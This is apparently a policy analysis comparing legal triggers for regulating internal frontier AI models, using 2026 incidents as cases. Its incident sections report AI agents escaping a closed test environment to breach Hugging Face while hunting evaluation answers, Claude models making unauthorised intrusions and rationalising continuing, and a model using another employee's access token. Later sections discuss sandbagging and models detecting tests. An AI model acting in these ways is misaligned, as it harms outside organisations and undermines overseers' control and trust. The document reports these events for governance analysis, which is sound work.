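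They would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set clear safety rules and procedures for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that tried to get around the bans could face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

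Under this approach, a company could not defend itself by keeping a model internal, because the offence would be complete before anyone outside received access. But the ban on superintelligence would have the same problem as the early drafts of SB 1047, because a company starting a training run can only guess whether the result will match human performance across a broad range of tasks. A criminal penalty makes a wrong guess far more serious. The temporary pause would avoid some of this guesswork by stopping advanced development in general, but the summary gives no compute threshold or other test for what counts as "advanced".

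The bill's effect on existing models is also uncertain. A pause on development might not stop staff from using a finished model to answer questions or repair ordinary software. Fine-tuning the model would probably count as development, and using it to run experiments for its successor might too. The bill could therefore restrict internal use depending on the work the model does, even without a separate trigger for internal use.

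*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Senator Bernie Sanders' office on 3 September 2026, described the bill as forthcoming, but the trade publication MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced it that day. The bill has not become law and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The fullest summary is in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a company and its frontier models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

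The evaluations would follow a schedule, so an evaluator might examine a model months before its release, or one that the company never planned to release. How much this would add depends on how often "periodically" is and whether evaluators could insist on seeing every internal model. The 72-hour reporting period would start only when the assessment is complete, so an evaluator who discovered a serious danger on the first day of a two-month review might not have to report it until after the review ended.

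The government could block a model's "release or use", which appears to include internal use, only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A federal judge would decide whether to halt a model, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* by the newsletter writer BagheeraAltered (2026).

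This power would be hard to use on an internal model because the risk must be imminent. Poorly protected weights are dangerous because someone might steal them later, and a research model may be dangerous mainly because of what it helps to build next year. The cryptographic weaknesses that unreleased models found in 2026 probably wouldn't have counted as imminent risks either, since the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

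The draft would also override certain state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. Depending on the final wording, it could replace California's internal-use summaries with the evaluators' visits. The evaluators would probably learn more about each model than the state does from a summary, but the states might lose their own source of information. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argues that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

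An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as sensible policies that the company had advocated since June. But on 20 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had since promised changes. The published text was a discussion draft Anthropic had been circulating, so its triggers could change before any member of Congress introduces it.

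## When would each rule first apply to the same unreleased model?

The easiest way to compare these rules is to apply them all to one model. The following case is fictional.

A Californian company with more than $500 million in revenue and a small office in Dublin decides to train its first very large model. It fixes the size of the run and starts reserving chips 120 days before training begins. The run takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, costs $300 million and lasts 90 days at a constant rate, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP a day. Training starts on day 0 and passes 10^25 FLOP on day 3 and 10^26 on day 30. On day 60, staff in both offices try a snapshot of the model on some of their ordinary coding. From day 120, the model does much of the company's research. On day 240, the company starts selling in Europe and the United States a smaller model distilled from the large one, which it never releases.

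The table treats every rule as if it were in force, including the revoked executive order (with the Commerce Department's proposed quarterly notices), the vetoed SB 1047, and the bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. The EU AI Act has two rows, one for the narrow reading, under which only an offer to outsiders places a model on the market, and one for the broad reading, under which internal use does too.

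| Rule | First day | What the company must do | Does the sale on day 240 bring the large model into scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | About day −120 | Take part in federal testing, and hand over code, data or weights on request | Already in scope |
| EU AI Act, broad reading | Day −106 at the latest | Notify the Commission that the run will pass 10^25 FLOP | Already in scope |
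| Executive Order 14110 | Day −28 at the latest | Tell the Commerce Department about the planned run, then answer its questions | Already in scope |
| SB 1047 | Before day 0 | Secure the model, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol | Already in scope |
| SB 53 | Day 0 | Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protect whistleblowers, and follow a published safety framework | Already in scope, but the sale requires no public report on it |
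| EU AI Act, narrow reading | Day 60 | Support the "AI literacy" of staff using the system; no duties on the model's risks | Probably not |

The executive order requires a notice every quarter, so the next one would be due within 92 days of the company's decision, depending on when in the quarter the company decides.

Days 3 and 30 are missing from the table because most of these rules depend on what a company plans, so passing a threshold changes little. But if the company had underestimated how much compute the run would use, the EU AI Act would require it to notify the Commission within two weeks of day 3. Day 30 could also matter under SB 53, because a company training its first frontier model might argue that it needs no framework until training has passed 10^26 operations.

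### What internal use adds

The rules that start earliest do not necessarily require the most once staff begin using the model. Under the executive order, the government would know about the training run and the security of the weights well before day 60, but the company would not have to report that its staff had started using the model, so officials could find out only by asking. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, officials could ask to test the model at any time, and internal use would give them no new powers.

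SB 1047 would require much more at this point. The company would have to assess whether the model could cause critical harm before the coding trial on day 60, and send the Attorney General a signed statement by day 90. If the trial counted as evaluation, these deadlines would move to day 120 and day 150. Under the broad reading of the EU AI Act, the documentation and the report on the model's risks would be due when internal use began. That date is similarly uncertain because the trial might still count as testing.

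SB 53 requires no review for a small trial. The company would have to review the risks when it decided to use the model extensively, presumably just before day 120, using whatever procedure its own framework set out. If its confidential summaries were due on days 90 and 180, the state might not learn of that review until the model had been doing research for two months.

Small changes to the case would greatly change these results. If the run used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the American rules would not cover the model, but the broad reading of the European law still would. If the company closed its Dublin office and kept the model's work out of Europe, the broad reading would be hard to apply. If the company had no revenue, California would require no framework or summaries from it, even if its model were dangerous.

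### What the sale of the smaller model changes

Suppose the large model has 2 trillion parameters and writes 1 trillion tokens of private text, which the company uses to train a model with 50 billion parameters. Writing the text takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training takes 3 × 10^23. The European Commission's method counts both, so the small model's total is 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold for systemic risk. The company must write documentation for the small model and publish a summary of its training content, but it does not have to assess systemic risks unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk.

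On the narrow reading, selling the small model does not place the large one on the market. A regulator could still argue that the large model was essential for providing the product, because the small model learned from text the large one produced. But if the duties began only with the sale, the large model would already have been doing research for 120 days.

The American rules already cover the large model, and the sale would mostly help a regulator enforce them. SB 1047's yearly compliance statements depended on commercial or public use, and a model that has produced the training text for a product looks more commercial than one confined to research. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires that a model be for use in commerce, and the sale would make that harder to deny.

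Under SB 53, the company would not have to publish a transparency report on either model, because it has not given the large model to a third party and the small one is far below 10^26 operations. A report on the small model might be required if the company had made it by cutting down the large network, since SB 53 counts the compute behind an earlier model that a developer modifies. Otherwise, customers could buy a product whose abilities came largely from a model with no public report.

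### The breach of Hugging Face

Two sets of incidents in the summer of 2026 raised similar questions for regulators. In one, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began reinforcement learning in May and June on several research models that it did not intend to release. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet from a training environment that was meant to be closed, and an internal team noticed around that time.

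According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, fixed the weaknesses it found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

The agents reached the internet again the next day. Between 11 and 13 July, while looking for answers to their evaluation tasks, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained private code and some internal data. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the breach on 20 July and disclosed the link on 21 July.

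Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer safeguards than customers get. The other, an internal-only model of comparable scale, had what OpenAI calls the "broadest confirmed role". Only a few OpenAI staff used it, for research.

OpenAI (2026) first called this second model a "pre-release model", which suggests a product on its way to market. A week later, the company said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. The difference matters legally because, on the narrow reading of the EU AI Act, duties apply long before release, but only to models on their way to market. Outsiders have little besides the company's word to judge whether a model is a prototype or a future product.

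### Anthropic's three incidents, and a fourth

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 evaluation runs. By the next day, the company had found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

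Each incident involved a different Anthropic model, although some press reports refer to only one. Two were the commercial models Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and the third was an internal research model that Anthropic had no plans to release generally. All three were doing exercises in an outside partner's test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that they did.

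Anthropic later revised this account. In August, while preparing records for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (getting models to behave as intended). In a longer assessment, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

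The four incidents happened during evaluations that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. A law that exempts evaluation as a harmless step before use would therefore not have covered the activity that caused the damage.

### The Commission's inquiries

Commission officials confirmed to Reuters on 31 July that both companies had told the European Commission about their incidents before announcing them publicly (Foo, 2026). On 2 August, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler represents some of these providers.

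In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of such requests. The AI Office had decided that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, quoted by Constantin, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. She did not name any companies. Public accounts do not make clear whether these were new requests in October or the ones from August.

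*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. It has not found that either company broke the law.

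### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The dispute is about Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development from the Act. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report.

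An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation. The Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could enforce it if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is hard to find in the text of the Act, though it makes sense as policy. "Placing on the market" and "putting into service" both describe something a company does with its product, and neither definition mentions the effects of a product that gets out by accident. EU law on genetically modified micro-organisms avoids this problem by regulating the laboratory from the start, so an escape is a failure under rules that already apply.

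Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also thinks the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models on the market, but the main model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. Küsters sees a structural gap, because companies run their most demanding tests before release. Aviation, by contrast, has independent investigators who cover accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones.

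The Commission has a better argument for the models that the companies sell. DIGITAL SME, a European association of small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is available in Europe and that OpenAI must therefore secure it and report serious incidents. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that GPT-5.6 had launched earlier in July. If it launched before the tests that led to the breach, the exemption would not cover Sol's part in them, since it applies only to testing before a model enters the market. The Commission could also argue that the version with reduced safeguards was the same model, because the Commission treats all versions from pre-training onwards as one model.

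Even if the tests came first, OpenAI intended to sell Sol, and the Commission expects providers to assess systemic risks from the start of pre-training. Some of Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But this argument is stronger for Sol, which had the smaller role, than for the research model. For the research model, the Commission would need to show that internal use counts as placing a model on the market, or persuade a court to accept its argument about escapes.

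Timing is also a problem. The duties for general-purpose models already applied in July, but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers almost three weeks after the agents' last activity on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for something that happened before those powers began.

### Which duties would have come before the breaches?

A development-stage trigger would have put duties in place before any of these breaches, provided the models were large enough. SB 1047 would have required developers to have its safeguards and protocol ready before training. The government would have known about the runs under the executive order and could have asked to test the models under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. But OpenAI's statement that its research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol does not establish that either model passed 10^26 operations,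 and not all of Anthropic's models are certain to have done so.

One duty that starts before release was already in force. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to have a safety framework that covers internal use. Both companies have more than enough revenue to count as large, so the duty almost certainly applied to them. The earliest known Anthropic incident happened that same month.

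An internal-use trigger is less certain to have applied in time. Legislators usually exempt evaluation from such triggers so that companies can test their models freely, and all these breaches happened during evaluations. A few people used OpenAI's research model for research, which is unlikely to count as "extensive" use under SB 53. That use might have triggered SB 1047's assessment duty if the research went beyond testing the model, or the EU AI Act under the broad reading if someone was using the model in Europe.

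A market-entry trigger would never have applied to the two internal research models. On the Commission's interpretation, planning to sell the commercial models was enough to require risk assessment and security from the start of pre-training. A rule like SB 53's transparency report requirement, which applies once a model is made available to a third party, would have applied before the breach only if the model was already on sale. Giving a model to an outside partner mainly for evaluation, as Anthropic did, does not count as deployment under SB 53.

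Incident reporting could begin only after the event, sometimes long after, because the reporting period starts when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face breach a week after it ended. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. Under the Commission's argument about escapes, a duty also begins only once a model has affected somebody outside the company.

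Some serious incidents might not be reportable even then. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, says that incidents during testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk are a problem for American lawmakers. California's definition of a critical safety incident would probably exclude most of that summer's incidents. Much of the outside scrutiny came from agreements the companies made themselves. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models, and METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's.

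An earlier duty might not have prevented any of this. OpenAI already had an isolated test environment and a monitoring system, and its staff saw warning signs in May and June without recognising how serious they were. SB 1047's security requirements were mainly meant to protect models from attackers, and its protocol dealt with harm on a much larger scale. A company could have met both requirements and still made the same mistakes. Anthropic would probably have described its test environment as sealed in its protocol, because it believed this was true.

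A published protocol might have helped by letting outsiders check whether a company followed its own rules on when to shut a model down. If OpenAI had promised to stop an evaluation whenever agents got around their network restrictions, the staff on call on 27 June would have had less freedom to let it continue. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It is impossible to know whether a promise written before training would have covered those signals.

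## Would another trigger work better than training or release?

OpenAI's research model took part in the breach of Hugging Face weeks after its reinforcement learning had begun. OpenAI never planned to release the model, so a duty that begins at release would not have applied to it. A duty that begins with training would have applied long before anyone could see this danger. Legislators can instead attach duties to a model's use inside the company, to what tests show it can do, to the kind of company that builds it, or to changes in the model over time.

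Kwon and Casper describe three gaps that an alternative would need to close. Laws often leave it unclear whether they cover internal models. They require checks at fixed moments, although internal models change continuously. And regulators cannot find out which internal models exist unless companies tell them. An agency may have the power to demand a model's code or weights, but it can use that power only if it already knows which company to ask. New York will learn from its register of developers whom to ask, but not which models they are running.

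### Internal use

An internal-use trigger needs a way to distinguish trying a model from using it for work. The number of staff who use the model is easy to count but is a poor guide to risk.

How much of the company's research the model does is more relevant. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Alan Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, including how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes on computing instead of people, and how often staff rely on AI for major decisions such as what to train next. Each measure can mislead on its own. For example, computing's share of the budget would also rise if chips became more expensive. The paper therefore recommends using several together.

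That is sensible for research but awkward for a law, which needs a definite line. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic already publishes figures of this kind but has not proposed a value at which limits would begin. The paper suggests instead letting a company continue only if the people responsible show that they understand what they are building. This directly addresses the central worry about automated research, but an examiner would still have to decide how much understanding is enough.

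A model's permissions are probably the best trigger. A company can list what its models may do without human approval, such as running code on its servers, changing the training software or starting a training run. Chan and colleagues consider such lists one of the more feasible measures to start with. Permissions also suit a legal rule because somebody has to grant each one and the access system can record the date. A law could require a risk assessment before a model is first allowed to start training runs by itself, whatever the company calls the project.

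Kwon and Casper discuss triggers based on how a model is used, though they favour no single solution. A duty might begin when a company relies on a model for consequential work, when the model can reach sensitive infrastructure, or when it runs with reduced safeguards. The main objection is that regulators would depend on the company's own description of all three.

The start of reliance is especially hard to date. Suppose that in March an engineer lets a model snapshot suggest changes to the training code. In April the model submits the changes itself and a colleague approves them. By May the colleague is approving them without reading them, and by July nobody on the team could easily do the work without the model. The company never decided to deploy the model. Its permission list has not changed since April and still requires human approval, although that approval is now largely a formality.

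A law could deal with part of this problem by requiring developers to report what models do in practice as well as what they are permitted to do. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what proportion of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews, and whether models usually work unsupervised for seconds, minutes, hours or days. A sharp fall in the proportion reviewed would reveal the change in May. Permission lists also miss models that exceed their permissions, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it used another employee's access token. It would be safer to base the trigger on which credentials and networks a model can reach, whether or not it is allowed to use them.

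A cruder alternative is a limit on the total computation a company uses to run a model internally. Kwon and Casper think this would be harder to game, and it would also cap how long a model could run before the company had to secure it properly. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a model with 100 billion active parameters, at two operations per parameter for each token, would reach it after writing 5 trillion tokens. Ten thousand copies each writing 50 tokens a second would take about 116 days, while a single copy would take more than 3,000 years. The limit would therefore cover a large fleet of harmless office assistants but miss one agent with the power to start training runs. It could work as a backstop when companies claim their heavy internal use is still a trial, but not as the main trigger.

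### Measured capability

Duties could also begin when a test shows that a model can do something dangerous. This trigger is attractive because it depends on the danger itself. It would cover a small model distilled from a large one if the small model had the same abilities, however little compute its developer had used.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, shows what such a threshold might look like. A model reaches the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The company also treats the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. In the policy's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain in effective scale. At double the pace,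 the yearly gain would be 81-fold.

Doubling the pace of progress is a much higher bar than doubling staff productivity. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's employees reported an average fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, yet the company judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. Outsiders can reasonably disagree about such judgements, as Cotra's reading of METR's later investigation shows.

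Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. In the policy's public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) said that Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. So it also used a simpler rule, under which it would write a report on sabotage risks for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Legislators could adopt a similar rule, since comparing two models is much easier than predicting how one will affect the pace of research.

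Other relative thresholds would move as the technology improves, unlike a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Applying this definition requires knowing how good the best model is, but that model may be inside a company that has published no scores for it. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

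A threshold of this kind is only as reliable as the tests used to apply it. Chan and colleagues list several weaknesses. Benchmarks leave out much of the ambiguity and coordination of real research, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of all Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, so they could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that hid their abilities, and another tried to identify them by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. In the first phase, the second team misjudged all but one of the models. This shows that a clean test result can be wrong, but not how common sandbagging is, because the researchers had created the behaviour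 on purpose.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if dangerous properties trigger regulation, developers will have an incentive not to look for them. The public currently relies on those developers for most of what it knows about the risks. A law could counter that incentive by requiring tests and having outsiders run them, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the working group that Governor Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047, describes thresholds based on risk evaluations as promising but notes practical obstacles.

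The law would also have to specify when the tests take place. If a test three months into internal use finds that a model can automate research, the model may already have written much of the company's code. Stopping it would then be expensive, and everyone involved would face pressure to interpret the result generously, as would a regulator who first sees a nuclear plant when it is ready to start. Letting the model continue while the company builds safeguards would mean accepting the risk that the trigger was meant to prevent. Timing is a particular problem for Anthropic's second criterion, because a company may recognise that progress has doubled only after the model has been speeding up research for some time.

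The obvious remedy is to require a test before staff use the model for real work and to repeat it later. But internal use would then trigger the test, and the capability it measures would determine how strict the next duties are. Capability seems much better suited to that role than to being the trigger on its own.

### The company

In a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

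Once a company is covered, nobody has to establish when it deployed a model. The company would report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. The duties would be the same whether the company called its work a new model, an update or an experiment. For example, OpenAI described its research model first as "pre-release" and later as a prototype, but that change would not have affected its duties.

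One argument for regulating frontier developers as companies is that they resemble banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory doesn't normally become riskier because of something its maker does later. AI developers are more like banks because they keep changing and running their models. Regulating the company can also cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as a poorly guarded training method or a combination of two models that are each fairly safe alone. It might also cover a written account of how to break a widely used cipher, like the findings that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026.

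A company might try to avoid the trigger by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related firms as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be conspicuous in such a small industry. This is convincing for the largest developers. Deciding which spending counts might be harder, because under the sample wording that depends on whether research has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model with something like human adaptability.

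The proposal would cover some developers that SB 53 largely misses. It would apply to a start-up with no revenue and a $2 billion research budget from the year in which the company planned to spend the money. Andreessen Horowitz prefers thresholds based on revenue, arguing in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that thresholds based on compute or training cost are unlikely to protect small companies. The venture capital firm invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in the outcome.

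A spending threshold would miss other developers. The fictional company from the earlier comparison trained its model for $300 million, and this rule would not apply to it if the rest of its research cost less than $700 million a year. Smaller developers can also catch up. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $125 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread this way, and say they have no very good answer for the models behind the frontier. They maintain that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need separate rules.

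Thresholds based on a company's size can also cover too many companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that they may cover huge firms from other industries that are only exploring AI. Counting only spending on general-purpose AI, as the Carnegie proposal does, avoids most of this problem.

A more basic limitation is that the company's size determines who has duties but not when each one falls due. A rule that requires disclosure of a "major decision" works only if someone recognises the decision, and staff may gradually come to rely on a model without anyone making one. The regular reports would eventually reveal that reliance. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss hybrids, in which training one sufficiently large model brings the whole company under regulation. SB 53's heavier duties already work partly like this.

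### Change or calendar

Another approach is to require a new assessment whenever a model changes materially, or after a set time. EU signatories must already update their reports when their earlier justification no longer holds. SB 53 combines quarterly summaries with criteria for change that companies write themselves.

Kwon and Casper show how such a combination can miss changes to a model. A company assesses an internal model in January. In February, engineers fine-tune it every day, connect it to more tools and use it in more of their routine work. Under the company's criteria, each change is too small to require a new disclosure. By March, the model may be substantially more capable than the one the company assessed. It may also have split into several variants, each developing differently. The quarterly summary then describes the model as it was on one day and includes little of the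 supporting evidence.

If each day's work made a model just 0.5% better at some task, the model would be about 35% better after 60 days. A company that compares today's model only with yesterday's would never see a material change. The law should therefore require a comparison with the last version that the company fully assessed.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* sets out a procedure that does this. The developer first asks whether an internal system is riskier than any it has released, because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes its goals harder to check. Fixing a bug or adding one tool does not count by itself. If the system is riskier, the developer asks whether its last argument for safety still holds. That argument should cover the model's ability to cause harm, its inclination to do so and its opportunities. If any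 of these has increased since the last report, the developer has 14 days to send an update. Otherwise it reports after three months, so that many small changes can be seen together.

The procedure would work well for a developer that monitors its models carefully and reports honestly. A careless developer might not notice that its safety argument had failed, and staff could keep using the riskier system during the 14 days. Even careful people can disagree about when such a duty began. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a forum post, accuses the company of missing a deadline in its own policy, which requires such a discussion when the company releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic treated the announcement on 7 April as the public deployment of Mythos Preview, and an earlier deployment date would have meant an earlier deadline.

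Fixed dates avoid most of these arguments, but they have two drawbacks. The first is delay. Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks before its announcement. If reports are due every 91 days and a model enters internal use on a random day, a period that long has about a 54% chance of falling entirely between two reports. With reports every six months, the chance rises to about 77%.

Regular deadlines can also make tests worse by rushing them. Anthropic once promised to evaluate its models every three months. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished one round three days late because the extra time allowed better testing, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed evaluations. But a longer interval leaves more time for unexamined changes.

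Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They recognise that running complex tests this often could be a burden, though developers already run similar ones for their releases. For companies whose models change daily, Kwon and Casper also consider continuous oversight, in which the developer keeps records for an auditor to check and a regulator to inspect occasionally. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour. Such logs would help close the information gap, but regulators would need staff who could interpret them.

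### Combining triggers

A law doesn't have to rely on a single trigger. Stix and colleagues recommend a "Swiss cheese" approach to internal deployment, in which several imperfect protections make up for one another's gaps. They suggest testing for scheming before internal use, basing each employee's access on need, setting up two internal oversight bodies, and giving selected government agencies a description of each system before staff start using it. These recommendations are for companies, but a law could layer its duties in a similar way.

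The principle would be to ask for each duty when the developer knows enough to carry it out:

| Trigger | What the developer knows | Duty | Cost if the model is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a large training run | Compute, location and security arrangements | Notify the government; secure the weights | A short report and some unneeded security |
| Wide internal use, or permission to take high-stakes actions | Results from tests on a nearly finished model | Test the model and assess its access and safeguards | Days or weeks of testing and delay |
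| Material change, or three months without a report | Incidents and patterns of real use | Update the assessment | Staff time, most of it for checking earlier results |
| Release | Test results and experience from internal use | Publish the risks and safeguards | Public disclosure and possible loss of trade secrets |

Matching duties to what is known about a model would reduce the cost of false alarms. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 models crossed that threshold and only 20 needed close attention. A single trigger that required full testing at 10^26 would impose 180 unnecessary test programmes. A layered law would require 180 unnecessary notices, which would cost much less. The Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule, for example, would have taken each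 company roughly 330 hours a year. Of the 180 harmless models, only those that companies used widely or gave significant permissions would go on to testing. The saving would be smaller if most companies used most of their large models in these ways.

*Beyond Training* (2026) describes compute as a useful first screen for capable models, but not as a way to govern what happens after training. The California working group also advised against using training compute alone.

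Layered duties help less if they all depend on the same threshold. If every duty applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a more efficiently trained model would escape them all, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 may fall below that line. It would be better to base the duty to test before wide internal use on a company's spending, and keep the compute threshold for notices about planned training runs. A company that spends heavily would then have to test a powerful model even if training it took little compute.

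A layered law would also have to cover tests that could affect the outside world, since all the known breaches in the summer of 2026 happened during testing. A trigger based on access could apply to any test in which a model can run code on a machine connected to the internet. That trigger would not have helped Anthropic, which believed its partner's test environment had no such connection, so security duties would have to include checking that the environment is offline.

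More layers mean more boundaries to dispute and more paperwork, especially for a new company without a large legal team. To reduce this burden, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes scaling each report to the increase in risk and letting developers reuse recent tests that are still valid. Anthropic also recommends exempting smaller developers, which is reasonable for audits but riskier for basic security, since a small company's model weights can be stolen too.

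Nobody has measured how often any of these triggers would raise a false alarm or miss a dangerous model. California's internal-use summaries are confidential, and New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect. There is also little evidence on how much testing is enough before internal use. After Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the worst behaviour, the Institute for Security and Technology argued that such tests are necessary but cannot be the main means of control. No published study compares the findings of a one-day check with those of a longer one, so a legislature that set a fixed testing period would be guessing at the right length.
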